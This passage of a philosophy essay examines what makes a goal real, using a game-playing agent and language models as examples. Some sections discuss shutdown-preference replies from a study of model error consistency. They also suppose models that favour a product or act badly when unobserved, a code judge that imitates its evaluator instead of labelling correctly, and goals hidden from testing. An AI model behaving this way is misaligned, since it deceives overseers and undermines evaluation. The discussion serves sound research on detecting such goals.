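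In some cases, the evidence may still not settle what counts as an error. In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett describes two people who agree exactly about what a device will do but interpret it as two different Turing machines. (A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols according to a fixed table of rules.) On both interpretations the device sometimes makes errors, but the two people disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett says the question of which machine it really is has no answer.

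Suppose someone types each number from 1 to 20 into a device, and a lamp lights up for 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19. One observer says that the device detects odd numbers and makes two errors, at 1 and 2. Another says that it detects prime numbers and makes two errors, at 9 and 15. They agree about when the lamp lit up and how many errors there were, but their lists of errors don't overlap. We could choose between these descriptions by favoring "odd" as the simpler idea, or by testing larger numbers. According to Dennett, nothing guarantees that there will always be a way to choose.

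On the pattern account, a system makes an error only relative to an interpretation. This is a minor problem when one interpretation is far better than its rivals, as it usually is when people do sums. But when two interpretations fit about equally well, an engineer who asks whether her device malfunctioned may have to accept that it did under one and didn't under the other. A dispositionalist like Schwitzgebel might reach a similar verdict by calling this an in-between case.

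### When the observer is wrong

An observer can still be wrong, and clearly is if the goal she ascribes predicts the agent's moves no better than chance. The coin agent has four buttons, so random guesses will be right about a quarter of the time. If she claims that the agent is trying to stay near the start, and her predictions are right no more often than that, she has not identified a pattern in its behavior.

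An observer can also save a bad interpretation by inventing beliefs. In Dennett's example, someone insists that a woman didn't believe her gun was loaded, because she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, then explains that fantasy by something else, and so on. Similarly, someone who is sure that the coin agent wants the coin could explain away each coin it ignores by saying that it thought the first was a decoy, mistook the second for an enemy, and planned to come back for the third.

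These stories take bits to state, so we can estimate when one is worth including. If a goal correctly predicts 95 per cent of levels, a level that goes as predicted takes about 0.07 bits to record, and one that doesn't takes about 4.3. Explaining one failure with a false belief therefore saves a little over 4 bits. If the belief takes 30 bits to state, it has to explain at least eight failures to save bits overall. The belief that the background ledges are solid could easily explain that many, but the belief that the coin in level 312 was a decoy could explain only one.

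The same arithmetic gives one answer to how often the agent could fail before we had to withdraw the goal. If we record only whether the agent reaches the end of each level, "it is trying to reach the end and is good at it" shortens the record of 1,000 levels until the agent fails in nearly 400 of them. This mostly limits the claim that the agent is good at it. A beginner who loses every game to a chess champion is still trying to win, and an observer who assumes so will predict many of her moves. On either account, an agent could fail in almost every level and still have the goal, as long as it makes the kind of moves that someone with that goal would make.

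### Consistent and random errors in language models

So far we have supposed that the agent plays each level once. Replaying the levels would show whether it always fails in the same places or fails at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did something like this with language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal.

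They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose two models each answer a multiple-choice question 30 times, and the correct answer is A. The first says B every time, so its error is all bias. The second says A 15 times and B, C and D five times each, so its error includes both bias and variance. On one of the scales that Hägele and colleagues used, the second model's error is 1, of which about 0.33 is bias² and 0.67 is variance. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is about 0.67 for this model.

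We can score the coin agent 1 when it arrives and 0 when it fails, and compare two versions that each fail an average of 50 times in 1,000 levels.

| | Always fails in the same 50 levels | Has a 5% chance of failing in every level |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 50 | 50 |
| Bias² | 50 | 2.5 |
| Variance | 0 | 47.5 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.95 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, 500 programming problems, and questions such as whether the model would accept being shut down. For the programming problems, they ran the model's code through a set of automatic tests and recorded which ones it passed on each of 30 attempts.

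The clearest finding was that errors became more random the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. This could be because harder questions tend to need more reasoning, but the pattern also held when Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of each model's attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were considerably more random.

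The effect of a model's size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same.

They conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably be inconsistent, resembling industrial accidents rather than the pursuit of any stable goal. Current models may behave differently, since none of those tested is newer than 2025. The inference itself also has a problem.

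Bias and variance both measure distance from the answer the experimenters wanted, which may differ from the model's own goal. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, it most likely has a false belief about chemistry, but it could also be unable to do the calculation or be aiming at something other than the right answer. All three count as bias. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post by RobertM, makes a similar point about ability and adds that a rock is extremely coherent by this measure.

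Variance doesn't show that a goal is missing either. The version of the coin agent that fails at random has an error-incoherence of 0.95, yet it is a very clear case of a goal, because it reaches the end 95 per cent of the time in every level. When each attempt either succeeds or fails and every task is equally hard, error-incoherence equals the success rate. RobertM points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as very incoherent, although its total error would be tiny. A member of the research team replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety.

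The measurements are still useful to both accounts. On the pattern account, they separate two kinds of noise. Someone like Brown could learn to predict the consistent errors, as he did with the wide pits, but nobody could predict the random ones from the question alone. On the dispositional account, the measurements distinguish a model with a firm disposition to give a wrong answer from one with only a weak tendency to give the right one. Kripke's objection is hardest to answer for the firm disposition, because a consistent error looks most like a different rule.

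The results most relevant to goals come from the questions about shutdown, where the model has to state a preference. Hägele and colleagues print a series of Sonnet 4's replies to one question about being disconnected, chosen because its variance was among the highest they found. The model switched between the two options on almost every attempt. Neither "it wants to avoid disconnection" nor "it is willing to be disconnected" would predict those replies much better than a coin toss, so on the pattern account they are no evidence for either goal. A dispositionalist would say that the model has no settled tendency either way, at least in answering this question. It would therefore be a mistake to treat any one reply as the model's real preference and the others as errors.

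## Goals that never show in behaviour

Even in the levels where the coin agent failed, its goal showed in its run-ups and jumps. But a goal might never show. Suppose the engineers delete the coin agent after training, before anyone has moved a coin, and that it would have run past a coin halfway along a level and carried on to the end. Was it trying to reach the end rather than get the coin, even though everything it did fitted both goals equally well?

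A dispositionalist can say that the coin agent had the goal even though its behaviour never showed it. A glass that was melted down before anyone struck it was still fragile. Likewise, the agent was already disposed to run past a moved coin, and deleting it only prevented the engineers from finding out.

Most of the behaviour characteristic of an attitude may never happen. Schwitzgebel points out that for a narrow attitude, such as wanting a plum rather than a peach, the pattern lies mostly in what the person would do. He allows that some attitudes may be different, and suggests that love might require tendencies that a person actually shows. Goals seem not to require this, even though a goal is what a system is trying to bring about, and it sounds odd to say that someone is trying to do a thing she has done nothing towards. If a woman decides at bedtime to learn Greek and dies in her sleep,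 it seems natural to say that for a few hours she had a goal that she never acted on.

### Having a goal and being ready to acquire one

An adult believes a vast number of things but can have only a few of them in mind at once, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* notes. Schwitzgebel gives the example of Lisa, who believes that Lincoln was a great president even in dreamless sleep. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief.

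The philosopher Robert Audi distinguishes dispositional beliefs from mere dispositions to believe. Someone who believes that Lincoln was great holds that belief even when she isn't thinking about him. She has probably never considered whether he owned fewer than 400 hats. If someone asked her, she would immediately think that he did, but she would be forming a new belief rather than recalling one she already had.

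The same distinction applies to goals. If a system would pursue something under a new condition, that condition might reveal a goal the system already has or give it a new one. The dispositional account needs a way to tell these cases apart, or it will ascribe far too many goals.

In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan (2007) approaches the problem by limiting what can count as a trigger. He adopts Galen Strawson's rule that a trigger can't include turning something into an agent. (Strawson is the philosopher who imagined the Weather Watchers.) Milligan says he is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*. A pile of the chemicals that make up his body would also applaud if someone first assembled them into a copy of him, but nobody would say that the pile is disposed to applaud.

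Gandhi would have tried to commit murder if he had come to think that it was desirable and that the time was right, but it would be absurd to conclude that he had a murderous disposition. Milligan therefore adds his own rule that a trigger can't include a change in what the agent considers desirable. Someone who would act only after such a change has, at most, a disposition to form a disposition.

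Some philosophers have called this distinction a quibble. Milligan replies that it matters when we judge people's characters, because someone with a disreputable disposition is blameworthy or corrupt, while someone who is only disposed to form one is at worst morally weak. It should matter to engineers too, since a machine that already has a dangerous goal needs different treatment from one that could acquire it.

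The distinction between having a goal and being disposed to acquire it is fairly clear for the coin agent. Moving the coin changes the level but not the agent's weights, so it can only trigger a disposition that the agent already has. If the engineers instead resume training with coins in random places, and the agent starts to follow them after 500 levels, the training has changed what the agent pursues. Before that, the agent was at most disposed to acquire the goal of getting the coin. If we said that it had the goal all along, we would also have to say that an untrained network already has every goal that training could give it.

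Milligan's rule also excludes changes in an agent's beliefs about which actions would bring about what it wants, which seems too strict. Suppose a burglar walks past a house because he thinks the door is locked, but would go in and steal the silver if he learned that it was open. He already has the goal of stealing the silver before he learns this. On Stalnaker's formula, he is already disposed to do whatever would get him the silver if his beliefs were true, and learning that the door is open only changes which action that is. Similarly, if a machine behaves well only because it expects bad behaviour to fail, and would behave badly on learning that it could succeed, it already has the bad goal.

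Language models are harder to classify, because a prompt can either reveal a goal or supply one. Suppose a model gives fair advice about shoes, but recommends one brand whenever the prompt says that nobody will check its answers. The prompt doesn't mention the brand, so the model plausibly favoured it already. If the prompt instead tells the model to promote the brand, it supplies the goal, and the model previously had only a general disposition to do as users ask. If the prompt asks the model to play a shoe salesman without naming a brand, the model might still promote the same one every time, which could reflect a standing preference or just its idea of a salesman. None of these prompts changes the weights, so unchanged weights don't show that a language model had the goal before it read the prompt.

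### How much has to show

On the pattern account, whether the deleted coin agent had a hidden goal depends on whether a pattern can include what the agent would have done or only what it did. Dennett wants us to take seriously the "self-contradictory air" of "indiscernible pattern". But he also says that creatures with different senses or interests might easily see patterns we miss, and that those patterns would have been there all along.

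Dennett's description of a frame as a window on further data suggests how a goal could be hidden. A window that shows only the first ten columns of a noise-free bar-code frame contains 100 black dots, and "all black" describes them perfectly. Adding that the dots belong to a series of bars would make the description longer but no more accurate. If we widen the window to all ninety columns, the bars become an excellent description. A goal that hasn't yet shown in behaviour is like the bars seen through the narrow window.

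We can calculate how much a second goal must show in behaviour before it is worth ascribing. Suppose some levels contain a red gem, and in those levels the coin agent stops beside the gem and never reaches the end. An observer who can see each level's layout has been assuming that the agent tries to reach the end and fails 5 per cent of the time. If she adds the goal "stop at the gem if there is one", stopping at the gem becomes the expected result. Each gem level then saves her about 4.25 bits, as with the false beliefs that explained failures.

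Suppose the second goal takes 40 bits to state:

levels needed = 40 / 4.25 ≈ 9.4

With nine gem levels, including the second goal saves about 38 bits, which is fewer than it takes to state the goal. With ten, it saves 42.5 bits, which is enough to make the description shorter.

It would be strange to say that the agent acquired the goal at that point, since its weights were the same in the first gem level as in the tenth. An observer's reasons for ascribing the goal can get stronger as she watches, but whether the agent has it shouldn't depend on how many gem levels someone ran. This is another reason to count what the agent would do. If one level in 1,000 has a gem, a range of 10,000 levels contains about ten gem levels, which is enough to justify the added complexity of a second goal even if the agent never plays any of them. A similar range of 5,000 levels would not be enough, so a supporter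 of the pattern account still has to say why one range is the right one.

The number of levels needed also depends on how reliable the agent is. If it otherwise failed only once in 1,000 levels, each failure would take about 10 bits to record, and five gem levels would be enough.

If the observer records the agent's moves, she needs even fewer levels. Suppose she assigns 90 per cent probability to the button she expects the agent to press and divides the rest equally among the other three. A move she predicts correctly then takes about 0.15 bits to record, and one she gets wrong takes about 4.91. If ascribing the second goal lets her predict nine moves towards the gem that she would otherwise get wrong, it saves her nearly 43 bits, so a single level could be enough.

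The dispositional account sets no such minimum. The agent could have been disposed to stop at gems even if no level had ever contained one. A dispositionalist would still need evidence to say so with any confidence, and she might sensibly ask to see the agent in ten gem levels first. She would treat the agent's behaviour in those levels as evidence of the goal, whereas the version of the pattern account that counts only actual behaviour treats it as part of what having the goal is.

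### Desires that could never show

The gem goal would show if the agent came across a gem. Philosophers have also imagined creatures whose desires would not show in any circumstances.

Philosophers who argue that a desire may never show in behaviour are usually arguing against the action-based theory of desire, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely held theory. On this theory, for Nora to want tea is for her to be disposed to get herself some. She may also enjoy the thought of tea and find herself thinking about it, but these are only side effects of her desire.

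Strawson's Weather Watchers have desires about the weather but cannot act on them. If they are possible, they are a counterexample to the theory that the core of wanting is a disposition to act. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks Strawson succeeds in refuting that theory. Strawson himself connects wanting more closely with hedonic experience, such as pleasure.

Unlike people with paralysis, the Weather Watchers are not even disposed to try to do things. Milligan says that a paralysed person still has that disposition, and that her situation is frustrating partly because her dispositions don't lead to actions.

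People have some desires of this kind too. Milligan's examples include wanting the sun to shine on some date in the distant future and wanting something in the past to have gone differently. He uses a story to answer the objection that these are idle fancies and not real desires. A man's best friend works for years on an obscure problem and concludes that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man wants his friend to be right, so he wants the substance to be water. He may want this very much, although he has no interest in the planet and knows that nothing he does could make a difference.

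Schwitzgebel, who counts feelings and thoughts as well as action, can accept all these cases. A dispositionalist who counts only action has to deny that Weather Watchers want anything. But her account of goals can still be plausible, because the Weather Watchers hope for good weather without trying to bring it about, and the man isn't trying to turn the substance into water. Hopes may not require any disposition to act, even if goals do.

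The Weather Watchers have no behaviour, so a supporter of the pattern account would find no pattern in it. He could conclude that they have no desires, or he could look for a pattern in their brains, since Dennett refers to dispositions of the brain as well as the body. Suppose a Weather Watcher's brain became agitated whenever rain approached and calmed down when it passed. Assuming that the creature wanted to stay dry might then shorten a description of its brain activity. The drawback of this reply is that the pattern would no longer be in behaviour, which would bring the pattern account closer to Fodor's view.

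If we disconnected the coin agent's buttons, its network would still calculate which button to press, and the agent would finish the level if someone reconnected them. So disconnecting the buttons wouldn't make it a Weather Watcher. It would be more like the paralysed person, who is still disposed to try.

In 1965, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans", who can act but suppress every wince and groan, although they dislike pain as much as anyone else. He then imagined people who won't even admit to having pains. One of them might think he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and then remember that screaming would disgrace his family.

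Putnam was attacking the view that statements about pain can be translated into statements about behaviour. Schwitzgebel does not hold a dispositional account of pain, but Putnam's story also raises a problem for accounts of goals, because the people in it presumably want to scream but never do.

Schwitzgebel gives two replies on behalf of dispositionalists. The first is that the desire to hide the pain masks the disposition to show it, just as technology on the planet PureWater stops sugar from dissolving. It doesn't matter how rarely the disposition manifests, because "normal" conditions need not be common. Most falling objects don't accelerate at exactly 9.8 metres per second squared, but physicists still find the figure useful. The second is that super-spartans have the right inner dispositions, since they think about their pain and draw conclusions from it.

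The second reply is stronger. The technology on PureWater is separate from the sugar, but a super-spartan's self-control is part of him. If Handfield and Bird are right, a relatively permanent part of something's nature can't mask its dispositions. In that case, a man whose character would always stop him from screaming is not disposed to scream, but he is still disposed to think about screaming and to remind himself not to.

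On the pattern account, much depends on how completely he hides his feelings. Perhaps he would put down a hot pan sooner if nobody were watching, or take a longer road to avoid a steep hill when his knee hurts. An observer who assumed that he was in pain and wanted to hide it could then predict his behaviour better than one who didn't. But if his feelings would not affect his behaviour in any situation, an observer would gain nothing by ascribing them to him.

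It is hard to accept that a man who never shows his desire to scream has no such desire, because he is aware of having it. It is much easier to accept that the coin agent has no hidden goal. If someone claimed that the agent secretly hated coins, but in a way that could never affect which button it pressed, most engineers would wonder what the claim meant. A supporter of the pattern account could simply reject it, and so could a dispositionalist who counts only action.

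### Resetting a frozen network

It is difficult to test a person for goals that haven't shown in her behaviour, partly because each test changes her. Someone who has turned down one bribe will remember it when she is offered the next. Engineers can avoid this problem with a trained network by freezing its weights, saving everything else that affects its behaviour, such as the conversation so far, and restoring the saved copy after each test. They can then run many different tests, each starting from the same state.

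This makes it possible to test many of a network's dispositions that would otherwise never manifest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines an agent in a way that fits this approach:

Γ: I → Π

Here I is the set of possible changes to the agent's environment, including no change, and Π is the set of possible policies. The agent Γ is a function that gives a policy for each change. For example, if a capable system that answers questions about the weather learns that its wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind", it will stop relying on the gauge and estimate the wind from its other instruments. A frozen network can do this only if something in its input shows that the gauge has jammed, because its weights won't change.

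For a dispositionalist who counts only action, Γ is close to a complete dispositional profile. It covers what the agent would do under every change, including those that never happen. Researchers can test only a small part of it, however. If a goal shows in a proportion p of inputs, and researchers choose n inputs at random, the probability that they miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Researchers who run 3,000 random tests have about a 5 per cent chance of missing a goal that shows in one input in 1,000, and a 99.7 per cent chance of missing one that shows in one input in a million. Thousands of random tests can therefore give good evidence that a network lacks a fairly common disposition, but almost none that it lacks a very rare one. To find a rare one, researchers need some idea of what would trigger it, which they might get from the training data or the network's internal activity.

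The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose a model would pursue some goal only when its input suggested that nobody was watching. If every test contained signs that it was a test, researchers could reset the model a million times without seeing it pursue the goal.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives an example of a goal that training might leave hidden. Developers train a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if all her labels are right, the model might learn to give either the correct label or the label she would give. The two match throughout training but differ for code with flaws too subtle for her to notice. The researchers prove that if a training strategy doesn't favour one fully capable agent over another, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator, even if the evaluator made no mistakes in training.

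Resetting the model would help researchers find out which goal it has. Suppose they take 200 programs that the model has rightly judged to be correct, and plant in each a subtle bug that they have good reason to think the engineer would have missed. They then ask the model about each program again, starting from the same saved state, and it calls 190 of them correct.

This result alone doesn't show that the model is imitating the engineer, because it may be unable to find the bugs. To check, the researchers could reset the model and ask it to repair the same programs without telling it what is wrong. If it fixes nearly all the bugs, lack of ability is a poor explanation for its earlier answers. The goal of giving the engineer's label would explain them much better than the goal of giving the correct label.

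A dispositionalist would say that the model had this goal before the tests and that the planted bugs triggered it. A supporter of the pattern account can agree if she counts what the model would do and if programs with subtle bugs are common enough in the range she considers. But if she counts only actual behaviour, she has to say that the researchers helped to create the pattern they were looking for. If they had given up after three programs, there might not have been enough data to make the goal worth ascribing, even though the model would have been the same.

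Some goals may not show until researchers alter the network itself, perhaps by training it a little more or by suppressing activity that seems to hold a response back. Audi's distinction matters again here, because the alteration could create the goal it seems to reveal. Researchers can check this by making the same alteration to a similar network that nobody suspects of having the goal. If both networks start to pursue the goal, the alteration probably created it. If only the suspect network does, that network was probably closer to having the goal from the start, and a dispositionalist might reasonably call this an in-between case.

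## What makes it this goal rather than another

Everything the coin agent did in training fits both "get the coin" and "reach the end". It also fits many other goals, such as going as far right as possible or touching something yellow. If the agent had one of these goals and not the others, something other than its behavior in the 1,000 training levels must make that true.

### What the agent would have done

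A dispositionalist says the goals differ in what an agent would do in levels it has never played. Three changes to a level would be enough to tell these four goals apart.

| Goal | The coin is halfway along | The end is on the left | The coin at the end is blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Go to the coin | Run left | Go to the end |
| Reach the end | Run past the coin | Run left | Go to the end |
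| Go as far right as possible | Run past the coin | Stay at the start | Go to the end |
| Touch something yellow | Go to the coin | Run left | Have no reason to go anywhere |

The agent's weights already determine how it would respond to each change, so one of the rows may describe it before anyone builds such a level. But the agent may not fit any row. If it would follow a moved coin only half the time, it would be an in-between case.

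Three tests with two possible results each can distinguish at most eight goals, and n tests can distinguish at most 2ⁿ. Twenty well-chosen tests could therefore distinguish about a million. But no finite set of tests will distinguish all the goals someone might think of. An agent that behaved as "get the coin" predicts in all three tests might still want any coin, or only a coin it can reach within a minute.

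### Goals that shade into each other

Some goals are so alike that hardly any test would distinguish them. Schwitzgebel explains this by the overlap between stereotypes. Someone who believes there are eight planets will look for the missing one if she sees a chart with only seven, and she would do the same if she believed the number of planets was one less than nine. The two beliefs differ mainly in how she would put the matter if asked. A description gradually becomes less apt as it gets further from anything she would say herself. It would be awkward to say she believes there are more than the four inner planets, and silly to say she believes Shakespeare probably had too low an estimate.

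Different kinds of attitude can overlap in the same way. Ethan, for example, can be described as wanting his truck more than a four-year degree, or as valuing it more. Schwitzgebel suggests that "wanted" may emphasize visceral attraction more, while "valued" may emphasize what Ethan thought about the truck.

We can use the earlier profile for "wants the coin" to estimate how much two of the coin agent's possible goals overlap. An agent that wanted to reach the end would also go to a coin at the far end and find another way past an obstacle. Those two rows account for 3 of the 8 points of weight, so the two goals share a little over a third of the profile. "Get the coin" and "touch the coin" would share nearly all of it.

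There may be no best choice between goals as close as these. Schwitzgebel borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Audi, in which a man crossing a stream avoids stepping on a craggy rock. It can be unclear whether the man believes that the rock is craggy, that the stone is craggy, or that the surface is. Schwitzgebel adds that it can also be unclear whether he considers it craggy, slippery or a poor foothold. Similarly, when the coin agent jumps over a pit, it may be neither clearly trying to avoid the pit nor clearly trying to avoid dying.

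This kind of vagueness is usually harmless. Few engineers need to know whether an agent wants to reach the last platform or the wall behind it. The vagueness matters more when two goals lead to similar actions in common situations but very different actions in rare, important ones. For example, a language model that wants to help its users and one that wants to please them will mostly give the same answers, but they will answer differently when a user asks about a business plan that is going to ruin him.

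### Whose stereotype applies to a machine?

If having a goal means matching a stereotype, the answer can depend on whose stereotype we use. Suppose most people have learned from films to expect that a machine that wants to finish its task will resist being switched off. Engineers who work with the machine expect only that it will try again after an error and try another method if the usual one fails. A machine that does both but never resists being switched off would match the engineers' stereotype well and the public's only partly.

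The machine is the same under both verdicts. Schwitzgebel can say that each group is right by its own standard, and that once we have chosen a group, whether the machine matches its stereotype is a matter of fact. He also accepts that stereotypes can be inaccurate. For example, the stereotype of fashion models may include a lack of verbal wit, even if most of them are witty. It therefore seems sensible to prefer the expectations of people who often have to predict machines, since they will regularly find out when their expectations are wrong.

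Schwitzgebel mentions that "territorial" already has a stereotype made for animals, and he thinks we could modify human stereotypes for other creatures too. But we know much more about what animals want than what language models want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at the goals of most animals in most situations. Someone who knows that a dog is hungry can work out from its behaviour where it thinks the food is. With a language model, she is often unsure about both the goal and the beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit its behaviour. The obvious guess, that the model wants to reduce its training loss (the measure of error that training pushes down), seems no better than guessing that a dog wants to maximise its genetic fitness.

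### Brown, Jones and Ella

On the pattern account, two goals can fit equally well even if they are not alike. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones, the men who bet on patterns in a series, each interpret a woman, Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but they simplify her in different ways, so they sometimes make different predictions. Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

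Suppose two interpreters each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. They agree on 900, of which both are right about 850 and wrong about 50. They disagree on the other 100, and each is right about 50 of them. Each is right 90 per cent of the time, and a list of his mistakes would take about 469 bits. Dennett adds that there may be no pattern in who is right when they disagree, in which case neither can use those mistakes to improve his interpretation.

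Dennett argues that even if Ella does kill herself, this would not show that Brown understood her better. Jones can treat her death as noise, just as Brown treated his wrong prediction about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett accepts that her behaviour in the last few seconds would have supported Brown, but says that both men chose to ignore such details in order to make quick predictions, and that there are probably warning signs just before every wrong prediction. He concludes that the two patterns could be equally real, with no deeper fact about which one describes what Ella really believed and wanted.

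Counting bits gives all mistakes the same weight, so failing to predict Ella's death counts for no more than failing to predict her dinner order. That is hard to accept, and her friends have good reason to prefer Brown's interpretation, which would have warned them. Dennett can agree, because he thinks the choice of pattern depends partly on how dangerous mistakes are. He would deny only that this makes Brown's interpretation truer.

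Davidson finds such cases much less troubling, because he thinks two good interpretations differ only as the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales do. 32°F and 0°C are the same temperature, and the formula F = 1.8C + 32 converts one reading into the other. Nobody doubts that temperature is real just because we can measure it on two scales.

Some goals differ only in this way. If we multiply every reward by ten, so that the coin is worth 100 points instead of 10, the same actions will be best. An observer who says the agent values the coin at 10 and one who says 100 will always make the same predictions. But no formula converts Brown's interpretation into Jones's, and if Brown and Jones bet on whether Ella will be alive next year, one of them will lose. Dennett therefore seems right that Davidson's comparison doesn't cover every case.

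The coin agent's two goals predict different behaviour when the coin moves, so they are not two scales for the same thing. Unlike Brown and Jones, supporters of the two goals could find out which fits better by moving the coin in enough levels, unless the agent's responses happened to be evenly divided.

### One blurred answer or two sharp ones

Suppose the agent would go to a moved coin in half of the levels and run past it in the other half, for no apparent reason. Schwitzgebel would give a single vague answer, that it "kind of" wants the coin. Dennett could instead accept two definite descriptions, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end", as real patterns, each with some noise.

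The sharp answers are useful because each leads to definite predictions. The blurred answer shows more accurately where those predictions are no better than guesses. Someone who knew both interpretations of Ella could do better than either Brown or Jones by expecting them to be right when they agreed and treating the outcome as a coin toss when they disagreed. Recording the outcomes of the 100 disagreements would take 100 bits, and recording the 50 mistakes among the other 900 predictions would take about 279. The total is about 379 bits, 90 fewer than Brown or Jones needs.

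She would also have to state a second interpretation of Ella, which would surely take more than 90 bits. But over 100,000 predictions she would save about 9,000 bits, which might be enough to offset that. On the shortest description of Ella, she could then go either way on some questions, perhaps including suicide, which is very close to what Schwitzgebel would say about her.

With enough data, a supporter of the pattern account may therefore have reason to prefer the blurred answer. She can keep the sharp answers, because they can still pass Dennett's test, but Ladyman and Ross's stricter test, which rules out redundant patterns, would give her more reason to give them up.

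### When the whole policy is known

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the problem of identifying an agent's goal goes far beyond near-identical goals and unlucky ties, and that even unlimited tests can fail to solve it. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them. They assume that the observer already knows the person's complete policy, which is what the person would do in every situation, so she has nothing more to learn from watching.

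To infer a goal from a policy, the observer also has to know how well the person pursues her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann represent this with a planner, p, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner p includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A perfect planner returns the best policy for any reward, while a forgetful planner returns a worse one. The observer knows the policy π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward R.

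This is impossible without further assumptions. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward, because a planner could ignore the reward and always return that policy. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward together. They show that three absurd explanations are always among the simplest. The last column of the table shows each of them applied to the coin agent as it jumps over a pit.

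| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent actually does in each situation, 0 for anything else | The agent jumped because jumping there was exactly what it wanted |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 for anything else | The agent hated jumping there and always does what it hates most |
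| Returns the agent's policy whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | The agent wanted nothing and jumped anyway |

The proof is short. Let (p, R) be the simplest pair that produces the policy π. Anyone who has this pair can recover π by running p on R. With a few more lines of code, she can turn π into any of the pairs in the table, for example by writing "give 1 for the action in π and 0 for any other". If these steps add at most c bits, then:

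K(absurd pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

As before, K is the length of the shortest program. The absurd explanations are at most c bits longer than the best one, however simple the best one is.

The result depends on using a programming language in which these steps are short. Someone could invent a language with a very short code for the sensible explanation, just as the letter "Z" could stand for the coin agent's whole record, but that would build the answer into the language.

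The same method works for reversing a goal. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative. Then:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

For example, if "it wants to reach the end and plans well" fits the coin agent's policy, so does "it wants to avoid the end and plans as badly as possible". The second description is only slightly longer. A machine that relied on simplicity alone to infer a person's goal would have almost no basis for choosing that goal over its opposite.

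Armstrong and Mindermann also suspect that the sensible explanation of a human being is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify all her biases. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. For an agent as simple as the coin agent, the sensible explanation may be about as short as the absurd ones, but then length still wouldn't favor it.

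A dispositionalist can't avoid this result by appealing to untested conditions, because the policy already covers every situation. Stalnaker's formula helps a little, since an agent that deliberately did the worst thing for its goal wouldn't count as having that goal. But someone could still say that the coin agent wants to avoid the end and believes that running towards it is how to get away. If that belief were true, running towards the end would satisfy the desire. To rule this out, the dispositionalist also has to assume that the agent's beliefs mostly fit what is on its screen.

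Schwitzgebel's version handles this better, since nobody thinks running to a place in level after level is characteristic of wanting to avoid it. The stereotype in effect provides what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about what counts as a likely goal or roughly rational behaviour. They think people must share assumptions of this kind, because people often agree about what others want and observation alone can't explain the agreement. But they also cite evidence that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so people may not all share the same assumptions. This makes it more important to say whose stereotype we are using.

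The result is a more serious problem for anyone who thinks compactness alone makes a goal real. An agent with no desires may not take many more bits to describe than an agent that wants to reach the end. The first agent's planner has to contain the entire policy, but the shortest way to write that policy may be a program that works out how to reach the end. The description would then use the goal to predict the agent while attributing no goal to it. Counting computation time, as Orseau and colleagues suggest, may not exclude this description, because such a program could take no longer to run.

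Dennett can also reply that someone who takes the intentional stance starts by assuming that the system is rational. This assumption excludes the agent that always does what it hates and the agent that acts without wanting anything, but not an agent that simply wants to do whatever it does. Stating that last agent's goal in full means listing what it does in every situation, which would not help an observer who wanted a quick prediction. The pattern account can therefore identify sensible goals, but only by adding an assumption of rationality that the behaviour doesn't establish.

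### Is a goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is directed towards a goal. Much of their argument concerns a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. One measure of its goal, proposed by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, is how well we can predict its moves by assuming that it is trying to get the cheese.

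It is hard to say exactly what the mouse wants. It may want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. It may want cheese with olives but not cheese on its own. Rajcic and Søgaard ask more generally how we can tell a goal described by n conditions from a goal with those conditions and one more.

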